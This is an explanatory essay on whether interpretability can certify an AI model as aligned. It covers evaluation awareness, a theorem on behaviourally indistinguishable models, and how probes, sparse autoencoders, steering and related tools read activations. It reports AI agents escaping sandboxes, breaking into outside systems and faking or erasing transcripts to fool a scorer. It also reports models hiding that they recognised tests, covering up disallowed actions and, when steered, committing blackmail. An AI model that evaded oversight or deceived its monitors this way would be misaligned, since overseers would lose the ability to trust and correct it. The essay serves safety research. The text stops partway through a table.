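# Certifying AI alignment from model internals: when confidence is earned and when it is false

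## What it means to judge a model's alignment from the inside

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside these systems while they work. Some researchers hope that interpretability will settle questions about alignment. An examiner would look inside a finished model, find nothing wrong, and conclude that people can trust it. Whether that conclusion follows depends a good deal on what "aligned" means.

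As a working definition, a model is aligned if it pursues the goals people have given it and keeps to the limits they have set, across the situations it may meet, including those where it could misbehave and get away with it. This last condition is the hardest to check. A model that behaves well only while supervised is not aligned, but the behavior that would show this happens when nobody is observing it.

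### Weights, activations and two kinds of test

A large language model consists of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Text enters the model in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The weights are arranged in layers, and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers for the next. The list of numbers a layer produces while processing a token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software picks one, and the process repeats.

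Many current models also write out a chain of thought, the reasoning that comes before the answer, and anyone with access to this text can read it. Activations hold rich information about a model's computations, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) calls them opaque to a human reader because they are lists of raw numbers. The paper's natural language autoencoders turn activations into written descriptions.

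A black-box test uses only what a model receives and what it writes or does, so reading the chain of thought counts as black-box testing. A white-box test also uses the weights or the activations. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A black-box tester checks that the answer is "Austin". A white-box tester finds that an internal component for Dallas activates one for Texas, and that Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. A second model that had only memorised the pair Dallas–Austin would give the same answer, but it would fail on a Texan town it had not memorised. A tester could distinguish the two models by their internal traces, but not by this single answer.

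### Why good behaviour does not settle the matter

A developer can test a model on millions of prompts, and deployment will still bring situations that none of them covered. Engineers accept this for bridges and aircraft, where the untested cases usually resemble the tested ones.

If a model may be deceptive, the resemblance can fail where it matters most, because the tester is looking for deceit. Amodei compares the method to asking people whether they are terrorists. The tester may learn something from how they answer, but nobody would rely on it.

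Reading the chain of thought helps, since it often shows what a model is about to do. But models can do part of their reasoning without writing it down, and that part seems to be growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also notes that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through written reasoning than its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

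The system that produces the written record can also tamper with it. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Investigators from METR, an independent evaluator, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days on site, working mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. The blogger James Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, counts no uses of the word "activation" in METR's 91-page report. He also highlights the report's finding that the agents expected a scorer to look at their transcripts, and had therefore looked into ways of faking, altering or erasing them. METR found small-scale spoofing in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out better attempts that it had missed.

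### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. It is a specific reason to worry about relying on finite tests, because a model that recognises tests can behave well in all of them, however many there are.

Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model by its internal mechanisms, describes one such case in his December 2025 talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a 0% rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's misalignment tests, but it had also become far better than its predecessors at noticing tests. Anthropic's researchers compared the model's activations on a prompt saying roughly "you're in a test" with those on one saying roughly "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted the difference from its activations as it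 ran. This is an instance of steering, which means adding or subtracting a chosen direction in the activations to see how behaviour changes. Afterwards, Sonnet seemed no longer to treat the tests as tests, and the researchers could go back to measuring its behaviour.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which the model had apparently recognised an evaluation without saying so. A tester who searches the chain of thought for remarks such as "this looks like a test" will therefore underestimate how often the model recognises an evaluation.

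Evaluation awareness does not require scheming. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) distinguishes two sources of it that look the same during a test. A model may be fragile, having learned some regularity of test prompts that is absent in real use, or it may use that cue strategically to pursue one objective under test and another elsewhere.

### Two models that no behavioural test can separate

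Santos-Grueiro's paper, from February 2026, also contains the clearest statement of what black-box testing cannot do. Its toy example is a ten-by-ten grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava. The testers generate 1,000 layouts, all with blue guardrails around the bridge. In deployment, the guardrails are there only half the time, but the lava is just as deadly. Three different agents could cross safely in all the test layouts. The first avoids lava whether or not it sees guardrails. The second relies on the guardrails to find its way and makes mistakes without them. The third follows the safe path when guardrail density is above 0.9, as in the tests, and takes a risky shortcut to save steps when density is lower. Testing 1,000 more layouts of the same kind would not tell them apart.

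An interaction is a history h = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ, aₜ), where each o is something the tester presents and each a is something the model does. A test regime E can reach only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ about the model's alignment specifies a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which gives the probability of action a for every possible history h, tested or not, and a cue z. The cue is whatever information the model has that correlates with being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its policy depends on such a cue and the cue shares any information with the regime.

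The theorem has three assumptions:

- The tester observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- The space of possible models includes some whose behaviour depends on the cue.
- Two different hypotheses, θ and θ′, prescribe the same behaviour on H_E and different behaviour somewhere outside it.

The proof then asks how likely the tester is to observe a given history. For a cue with discrete values, that probability is

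P_θ(h) = Σ_z P(z | E) · Π_i P(o_i | h_{i−1}) · π_θ(a_i | h_{i−1}, o_i, z)

The first factor, the distribution of cues under the test, and the second, which describes the tester's own protocol, do not depend on which model is being tested. Only the last factor involves the model, and by the third assumption it is the same for θ and θ′ on every tested history. So P_θ(h) = P_θ′(h) for every h in H_E. Test scores and transcripts are built from these histories, so their distributions are also identical, and no rule for reading them can distinguish θ from θ′ better than chance.

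One fair objection is that the theorem's conclusion follows almost directly from its third assumption, which stipulates that the two models agree on every test. Santos-Grueiro says explicitly that the theorem is conditional and not a universal impossibility result. As an existence proof, Santos-Grueiro used ordinary supervised fine-tuning (further training on examples) to turn Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, into one that complies when the prompt carries explicit signs of evaluation and diverges when the prompt conveys the same intent only implicitly. Such models are therefore not hard to make on purpose, but neither the theorem nor this example establishes how often training produces a θ′ rather than a θ by accident, which is what a developer would most like to know.

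A second, more practical result in the paper is that a model can act on the difference between test and deployment only as far as it can detect that difference. If the two are equally likely beforehand and the cue carries I nats of information about which one the model is in, then the probability of any action or set of actions differs between them by at most √(2I). This limit is zero when I = 0, but it rises quickly. A cue that carries 0.02 nats, about 3% of the information needed to tell test from deployment with certainty, already allows a difference of up to 20 percentage points.

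This gives developers a reason to make tests realistic. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind expects realism to help for a while and then probably fail, as models learn to recognize even realistic tests. Steering of the kind used on Sonnet 4.5 targets the same quantity, but the experimenter leaves the cue in the prompt and tries to stop the model from using it.

### What internal access would have to add

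The proof assumes that the tester records only behaviour. If the record also includes activations and weights, two models can match in every recorded action and still differ in the record. If two models of the same design act differently on any input, their weights must differ, because the weights and the input together determine the output probabilities.

Telling the two models apart in practice is much harder. First, the difference has to show up in something the examiner looks at. If the machinery for misbehaving stays dormant until a particular trigger, activations recorded on test prompts may look the same in both models, leaving the evidence in weights that nobody knows how to read directly. Second, the examiner has to recognise the difference as one of alignment. In the grid world, finding a component that tracks guardrail density is not enough to identify the third agent, because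 the harmless first agent also sees blue tiles and may well have that component too. The third agent differs in that density decides its route. To establish that, the examiner has to intervene, for instance by turning the component down and watching whether the agent heads for the lava.

So internal access separates the two models only if it reveals a difference, under circumstances the examiner can produce, that demonstrably governs how the model would act outside the tests. Santos-Grueiro considers this an unsolved problem. Researchers have not yet shown that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment rather than to a superficial heuristic or to behaviour specific to the test.

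### When the internal evidence decides

An examiner with both kinds of evidence needs a rule for cases where the two conflict. Internal evidence is dominant if the examiner follows it in those cases.

If a model behaved impeccably while its activations showed it working out how to hide something from its overseers, most people would trust the internals over the behaviour, provided the reading was sound. Trusting the internals is less comfortable when the model behaves badly and they show no sign of malice. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a model that inserts a security vulnerability into important monitoring code. The team wants interpretability to help establish whether the model was scheming or merely confused. That is reasonable for one incident with a definite hypothesis to check, but using clean internals to excuse bad behaviour in general would be much bolder.

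Internal evidence matters most when it does not openly conflict with behavioural evidence. A model may pass every behavioural test, but if the testers suspect that it recognised the tests, the passes count for little. If an internal examination also finds no sign of misalignment, the verdict rests almost entirely on that examination.

Judging a model's alignment from its internals requires readings that measure what they are supposed to measure. A signal labelled "deception" must track deception and not, for example, fiction about liars. The method must also have been shown to catch flaws in models known to have them, because finding no flaws is reassuring only if the method has passed that test.

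The examination must also have adequate coverage, which means it must account for enough of the model's computation and of the situations the model may meet. Coverage was still incomplete in early 2025. According to Amodei, Anthropic had found over 30 million features, or human-understandable concepts, in the mid-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, but thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

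Finally, the results must stay reliable once developers use them. Amodei proposes treating interpretability as the test set for alignment, kept separate from training. He argues that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on interpretability readings, since this destroys the readings' independence. They should also avoid consulting the readings too often while adjusting a training run, since each look leaks a little information about the test into training. Release decisions create a similar risk, because a company that needs a clean result before it can release a model has a reason to keep adjusting until it gets one.

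### How much to expect: Amodei and Nanda

Amodei's essay is the best-known statement of the hopeful view. His long-run aim is a "brain scan" for advanced models that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, treat it and scan it again, much as doctors do with MRI. He expected formalised versions of such tests to become a key part of how Anthropic tests and deploys its most capable models. He set a goal for Anthropic that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and said he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The two dates are a little hard to reconcile, but he said the earlier one mattered because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the tools were ready.

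Nanda was less optimistic the following month in the post *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He does not think any current research path, including interpretability, will give highly reliable safeguards against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He is hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*). He still wants the work to continue, because helping with the systems that come before superintelligence would justify the investment.

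Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. Amodei writes about finding most problems and Nanda about high reliability, and a tool can find most problems while missing the one that a capable model has hidden best. Nanda favours using interpretability to find evidence that AI is dangerous, and Amodei also thinks it is the most likely source of such "smoking gun" evidence. They disagree about scans that find nothing. Amodei wants a checkup that people can act on even then. Nanda considers finding nothing weaker evidence than finding a problem, and he sees no method on the way that would make it strong evidence that a superintelligent system is safe.

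### Two laboratories change course

Nanda's team acted on this view. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith and colleagues, 1 December 2025) announced that over the previous year the team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means working on problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, with measurable feedback on whether the work helps.

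Nanda explained the reasons in a talk the next day. The team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few learned components. For the first half of that year it tried to improve the scores by which the field judged such tools, and Nanda thinks he learned little from it. When the team then asked what the tools were good for, it found that they did well at suggesting unexpected explanations of a model's behaviour, but that much simpler methods worked better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or manipulate. Nanda drew a similar lesson from Sonnet 4.5, where a single subtraction had worked and years of ambitious reverse-engineering had contributed nothing. He added that models had recently become capable enough to show the worrying behaviours, so researchers could test their ideas on those behaviours directly.

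The team's companion post gives a reason more relevant to certification. The team judges interpretability to be good at qualitative insight but weak at being complete or precise. It therefore chose goals that do not require high-confidence explanations, and set aside the older ambition of proving beyond reasonable doubt that a system is aligned. It aims for "narrow incrimination rather than universal exoneration", which means gathering enough evidence about one suspicious act instead of trying to prove a global negative. Another obstacle is technical. Most of the field's methods analyse a single pass through the network, which produces one token, but the interesting behaviour of current models unfolds over long chains of thought in which every token involves a random draw.

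Anthropic's team announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. Jack Lindsey writes that the team had historically focused mainly on a long-term programme to fully understand how neural networks work by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now gives more weight to research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to studies of model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

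Lindsey's reasons differ in tone from DeepMind's and put more weight on need. Lindsey argues that white-box monitoring is becoming more urgent because black-box monitoring may degrade as models leave more of their reasoning unwritten. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026), published a day earlier, similarly warned that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops. Lindsey's other main reason is forensic. Claude and other systems had carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems and had tried to cover up disallowed actions. Working out why often depends on knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

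Both teams have moved away from seeking complete understanding, the goal that could most plausibly have supported certifying a model as aligned. Their new work leans towards catching and explaining particular cases of misbehavior. That makes sense when researchers are scarce, but it means the case for certification depends on partial tools. 2027 is less than a month away, and Lindsey's update does not seem to come from a team about to deliver a general-purpose scan.

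Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers gave up on reading networks directly because they misread the early evidence. They had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, an idea known as superposition. Cammarata attributes that evidence to ordinary and mostly fixable flaws in the early models and tools. Almost no neuron made sense in the last layer of InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata reports similar success with most neurons in far larger models, but offers the argument as a working hypothesis. If it holds up, coverage is more tractable than either laboratory has assumed. An examiner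 would still have to show which of those neurons, in what combination, determine what the model does when it could misbehave without being caught.

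## How the tools turn activations into evidence

Interpretability tools convert a model's activations into something a person can use, such as a score, a set of named parts, a sentence or a change in what the model writes. They differ most in the claims their results support. Some show only that an activation correlates with a property. Others show that the activation affects the model's behavior, which is the evidence the examiner of the grid-world agent needed.

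Most of the tools treat a concept as a direction, a list of numbers w of the same length as the activation h. To measure how far h points along w, researchers take the dot product w·h, multiplying each number in w by the number in the same position in h and adding up the results. The activations usually come from the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to.

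### Linear probes

A linear probe takes one activation, usually from a single layer and a single token, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The constant b shifts the score up or down, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value p between 0 and 1. For a deception probe, p estimates the probability that the activation comes from a deceptive answer.

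The direction w comes from labelled data. A researcher collects activations from honest answers (y = 0) and deceptive ones (y = 1), starts from an arbitrary w, and adjusts it to reduce the loss −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], summed over the examples. For each example, the slope of the loss with respect to w is (p − y)h, so reducing the loss moves w towards the activations of deceptive examples that score too low and away from those of honest examples that score too high. Examples that already have the right score have little effect on w. The mass-mean probe in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) skips the gradual adjustment and sets w to the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one.

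Only the labels connect either procedure with deception, so if the deceptive examples also tend to be longer, w will partly measure length. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies and deception. It mainly compares their training data, because that is where they differ most. One probe was trained on activations at the last token of true and false statements. Another used the same statements but presented them as the model's own replies to a request for a fact. A third used the activation at the model's "Yes" or "No" answer to a follow-up question.

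Researchers can remove some of the contamination. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, scores the activation once with the reply "Yes." filled in and once with "No.", then subtracts one score from the other to cancel whatever the context adds to both. It also tests larger probes, including a small transformer that takes activations from many tokens and layers as input. A larger probe can detect patterns that no single direction captures, but it can also more easily learn accidental ones.

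When a probe fails on new data, the information may be absent from the activations, or the probe may have learned the wrong direction. *Beyond Liars' Bench* checks whether the information is present by training a fresh probe on half of the new data and testing it on the other half. If the fresh probe succeeds, the activations contain the information.

Even a probe that never errs is evidence only of a correlation. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that high accuracy does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects in its later computations.

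### Sparse autoencoders

A probe can look only for a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It takes an activation x, splits it into features, and rebuilds the activation from them:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. It produces a list f of feature strengths, usually much longer than x, and the ReLU function replaces every negative number with zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is a direction, so x̂ is a sum of directions weighted by the feature strengths, plus a constant. Training on a large collection of activations then minimises a loss, which *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) gives as

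L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖W_dec,i‖

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which multiplies each active feature's strength by the length of its decoder direction, ‖W_dec,i‖, then sums the results and scales the total by λ. Without the length factor, training could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction. Minimizing the two terms together produces a description of each activation that uses few of the available features.

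The penalty also distorts the strengths. Suppose a single feature accounts for an activation, with true strength s and a decoder direction of length 1. The loss is then (s − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = s − λ/2. If s = 2 and λ = 0.4, the autoencoder returns f = 1.8, and a feature with a true strength below 0.2 is set to zero. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) says this shrinkage makes the recovered concepts less faithful. *Position* (2025) describes an alternative in a short primer, which is to drop the penalty, keep the K largest strengths and set the rest to zero. The penalty then no longer shrinks the strengths that are kept, but any feature ranked below K is lost.

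Training gives each feature a number but no name, so another language model usually names it. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the researchers took the 20 text fragments on which a feature was most active, showed GPT-4 five of them with the feature's strength at each token, and asked it when the feature fires. GPT-3.5 then used that explanation to predict the strengths in five other highly activating fragments and five random ones. The feature's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. *SAEBench* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which a second model gets the explanation and 14 shuffled passages, ten of them random, and has to pick out the ones that activate the feature.

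Random passages are a fairly easy test of a feature's label. If a feature fires only on dogs but is labeled "animals", the label will still score well, because few random passages mention any animal. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) therefore adds harder cases, in which the feature does not fire but another feature with a similar decoder direction does. A passage about cats might then show that the label is too broad.

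A named feature is evidence that the activation resembles those the model produces on a certain kind of text. This evidence is again correlational, and it depends on the name being accurate. Sparse autoencoders also commonly miss concepts. Their reconstruction leaves out part of every activation, x − x̂, and a concept that was rare in the autoencoder's training text may have no feature of its own. If an examiner finds no active feature for deception, the model may not be deceiving anyone, or the autoencoder may lack that feature. Sparse autoencoders are therefore better for suggesting hypotheses than for ruling them out, which fits Nanda's experience with them and *Position*'s argument for using them to discover unknown concepts.

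### Steering

Probes and sparse autoencoders leave the model's computation alone. Steering changes it:

h' = h + a·v

The experimenter chooses a direction v, a strength a, and the layers and tokens at which to make the change. The later layers compute from h' as usual, and the experimenter compares the model's behaviour with its behaviour on the same prompt without steering. The direction can come from a probe, from a column of a sparse autoencoder's decoder, or from the difference between activations on two contrasting prompts, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. A negative value of a suppresses the direction. Ablation removes it completely by subtracting the component of h along v: h' = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

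The two runs have the same prompt, weights and earlier computation, and differ only in the changed activation. Any difference in behaviour must therefore come from that change, apart from the random choice of tokens, which averages out over repeated runs. A probe cannot show that an activation causes a behaviour, because something else may cause both the probe's reading and the behaviour.

An activation of just two numbers is enough to show the difference. Let h = (2, 1), and let a deception probe have w = (1, −1) and b = 0. Then w·h = 2 − 1 = 1, and p = σ(1) ≈ 0.73, so the probe leans towards deception. Now steer by 0.5 along v = (−1, 1):

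h' = (2, 1) + 0.5·(−1, 1) = (1.5, 1.5)

The new score is w·h' = 1.5 − 1.5 = 0, which gives p = 0.5. The probe no longer leans either way.

This drop follows arithmetically from v pointing directly against w, so it isn't evidence about the model. Suppose the later layers add the two numbers, and the sum determines whether the model lies. The sum is 3 before and after steering, so steering doesn't change whether the model lies. If the later layers instead use only the first number, which steering lowers from 2 to 1.5, the model may well change its answer. The probe readings are 0.73 before steering and 0.5 after in both cases, so we can tell them apart only by the model's behaviour after steering.

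In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner asked a model for the colour of grass. Two features fired on the same token of the prompt, and both looked like "green" features, judging by the texts that activated them most and the output words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The researchers then looked at which later features each one feeds into, and found that the one with no effect leads mainly to the numerical colour codes used in programming. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing that feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. A steering result therefore holds for the prompts tested, and a feature that has no effect on one prompt may change the answer to another.

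The same team tested how well descriptions predict these effects. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 ten groups of three to five similar-looking features and had it rank each group by how likely the features were to change the model's answer. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 with only the texts that most activated each feature. Adding the promoted output words and the downstream connections improved the score to 0.355, but a feature's label is evidently still a poor guide to what the feature does.

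Steering can also mislead. If a is large, it can produce an activation unlike any that arises in normal use, and the resulting breakdown is easy to mistake for an effect specific to v. Comparing v with a random direction of the same length helps guard against this. Adding a direction also supports a weaker conclusion than removing one. Goel and colleagues found that strengthening one "desperation" feature made Claude Haiku 4.5 commit blackmail in a simulated scenario where it normally refuses. This shows that the feature can produce blackmail in that scenario, but not that it contributes when a model commits blackmail without steering. To test that, the experimenter would have to suppress the feature and see whether the blackmail stops.

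### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder takes a single activation and returns a few short paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, receives the activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description. The other copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an activation ĥ. It stops at the layer that h came from. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², and the researchers report progress as the fraction of variance explained:

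FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned h̄, whatever the description, would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

An ordinary language model has never received one of its own mid-layer activations as an input token, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start. They cut texts off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to produce Opus's answer from the activation, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The main training loop needs no more answers from Opus:

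1. Draw a batch of activations from the model under study.
2. Have the verbalizer write several descriptions of each activation.
3. Have the reconstructor turn every description back into an activation, and measure the error.
4. Reward the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier style.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to bring its outputs closer to the original activations.

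The last two steps happen in parallel. By the end of training, the FVE reaches 0.6 to 0.8.

The loss rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To check for this, the researchers paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information appears to be in the plain meaning of the text.

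That meaning can still be false, and this tool typically errs by inventing details. For a text on Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentions. Anthropic's companion post, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), says that such inventions are easy to catch by checking the original text, but that the same problem could affect statements about the model's reasoning, which are much harder to check. A good reconstruction score offers little protection against false claims. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an autoencoder that started from deliberately false descriptions reached nearly the normal score while almost all its claims remained implausible.

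A description by itself is a hypothesis about what an activation contains. Researchers can test it causally by editing the description, running both versions through the reconstructor, and steering the model along the difference between the two results. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 completes with "rabbit". They rewrote the description at the line break to be about a mouse, a house and cheese. Steering then worked about half the time, mostly producing lines that ended in "mouse" or "house".

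Steering along a direction that contains "mouse" might simply make that word more likely everywhere, so another of their experiments is more convincing. A system prompt hinted that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus nearly always gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered along the difference at a single token. This increased odd answers more than steering along a random direction did, although the edit did not favour the word for any particular number. The effect seems fragile, however, because the underlying behaviour did not appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

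The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for each activation it reads, so covering every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about ten thousand tokens. It is also a full language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain, which a linear probe has much less capacity to do.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle answers a question about one or more activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning copies of the model under study. The prompt contains the question, such as "Is this sentiment positive?", and a placeholder for each activation. Near the start of its computation, the oracle adds the activation v to its own activation h at the placeholder:

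h' = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

This is the steering formula applied to the oracle, with the strength set so that the added vector has the same length as h. The same oracle can therefore accept activations of any size, differences between two activations, or directions from a sparse autoencoder.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about a model's system prompt from activations recorded during a conversation, answering yes-or-no questions about texts (including whether a statement was true), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations they had received. Researchers can work out the correct answers to all of these from the text or the set-up. They usually can't do this for the questions an examiner cares about, such as whether a model is hiding a goal, so the oracle has to generalise from easier ones.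 The oracles can do so to some extent. Although they were trained only on the original models, they could sometimes name the secret word that a fine-tuned version had learned to hint at but never say.

An oracle may answer correctly just by reconstructing the text near an activation, because the activation carries much information about that text. Researchers call this text inversion. To rule it out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracles could not learn a detail such as the person's favourite food by reconstructing the prompt. For the open models, they answered such questions correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% without oracle training.

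Oracles also often give answers that have little support, because their training did not teach them to express doubt and the question itself suggests a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by about 10% in either direction. The researchers therefore give more weight to unprompted descriptions. A description that mentions Russian when nobody has asked about languages is better evidence that the model represents the user as a Russian speaker than a "yes" to a direct question about it.

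*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes improvements that include better conversational data, activations from several layers and a stronger injection. It predicts that the largest gains will come from a better unsupervised training task, which nobody has found yet. For now, an oracle's answer is evidence of a correlation at most, and is best treated as a lead to follow up.

### The Jacobian lens

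The Jacobian lens takes an activation and returns a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, either immediately or later. It needs no second language model. A model uses a fixed matrix, W_U, to convert its final activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, the predecessor of the Jacobian lens, applies W_U directly to an earlier activation, skipping the remaining layers. This works quite well near the end of the model but badly in earlier layers, which store information in a different form.

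Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for the difference by measuring what the remaining layers do on average. For each layer ℓ they compute a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Each entry gives the change in one number of the final activation per small change in one number at layer ℓ. The average runs over a thousand prompts, over token positions t, and over each position t′ from t onwards. On a single prompt, the matrix would mix the model's general tendency to say a word with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. Averaging isolates the general tendency. The reading is then

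lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h))

where norm rescales the activation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

This procedure also gives every token in the vocabulary a direction that researchers can use for steering. In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and name it. "Soccer" ranked high in the lens output just before the answer. When they swapped the activation's components along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" directions and left the rest unchanged, Sonnet answered "Rugby". The lens is defined causally, but as an average over many contexts, so a researcher still needs a swap or an ablation to show that a word matters on a particular prompt.

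In another experiment, they split the model's representation of each concept into a part built from 16 lens directions and a remainder. The lens part held only 6 to 7% of the variance, but swapping it brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder. This is good evidence that the lens finds what governs the model's reports about itself. The small share of variance also means that most of what an activation contains lies outside the lens.

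Some of that hidden content affects behaviour. Sonnet read a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective and supplied one, "unacceptable", but the word "adjective" never appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked which part of speech would come next, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model had used the grammatical fact even when the lens did not show it. An examiner who does not find "deceive" in the lens could likewise be missing a concept that the model is using.

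The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* calls it a welcome upgrade to the logit lens that takes little compute, but adds that it reveals the variables a model uses, not how the model computes them. The lens may not suit every model, since *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* describes an unsuccessful attempt to reproduce the results on a much older and smaller model.

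### Circuit tracing and before-and-after comparison

Circuit tracing tries to recover the computation between the variables. It starts from one prompt and the model's response, and produces a graph of the features that led to that response. The most direct method is activation patching, in which researchers run the model on a corrupted version of the prompt, restore one activation from the clean run, and see whether the original answer returns. Naseem calls this the gold standard for causal attribution, but the number of combinations to test soon becomes unmanageable. Another obstacle, described by Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, is that a feature is typically spread over a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Researchers therefore replace those parts of the model with transcoders, which imitate a layer's input-output behavior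 using sparse features. They estimate the influence of feature i on feature j as fᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ, the activation of i times the slope of j with respect to i, and keep the strongest links. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used such a graph when Opus 4.6 gave the right answer to a sum, 491, without mentioning that its calculation tool had returned 492. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91", from an answer the model had worked out before calling the tool, outweighed one for "ends in 92". Such a graph is a causal hypothesis about one response. It rests on approximations and can miss computation spread thinly over many features, so the important links need confirmation by steering or patching.

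To compare a model before and after training, researchers run the same prompts through both versions, subtract one set of activations from the other and average the result. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) does this at the middle layer for the first five tokens of 10,000 web passages, then translates each average difference into 20 candidate words. An activation oracle can also interpret the differences. Karvonen and colleagues gave theirs the difference for a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, and it identified the subject of the training even though the prompt was innocuous. The comparison is evidence of what training changed in the activations, but not of which changes affect behaviour. It requires access to the earlier model, and any flaw that both versions represent in the same way cancels out in the subtraction. Successes on narrowly fine-tuned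 models can also make the method look more effective than it is, because narrow fine-tuning sometimes leaves traces that are much easier to read than those of realistic training.

The table gives the claim that each tool supports before any follow-up experiment.

| Tool | Claim supported | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | Correlation between an activation and a labelled property | Can learn whatever else distinguishes the labelled examples |
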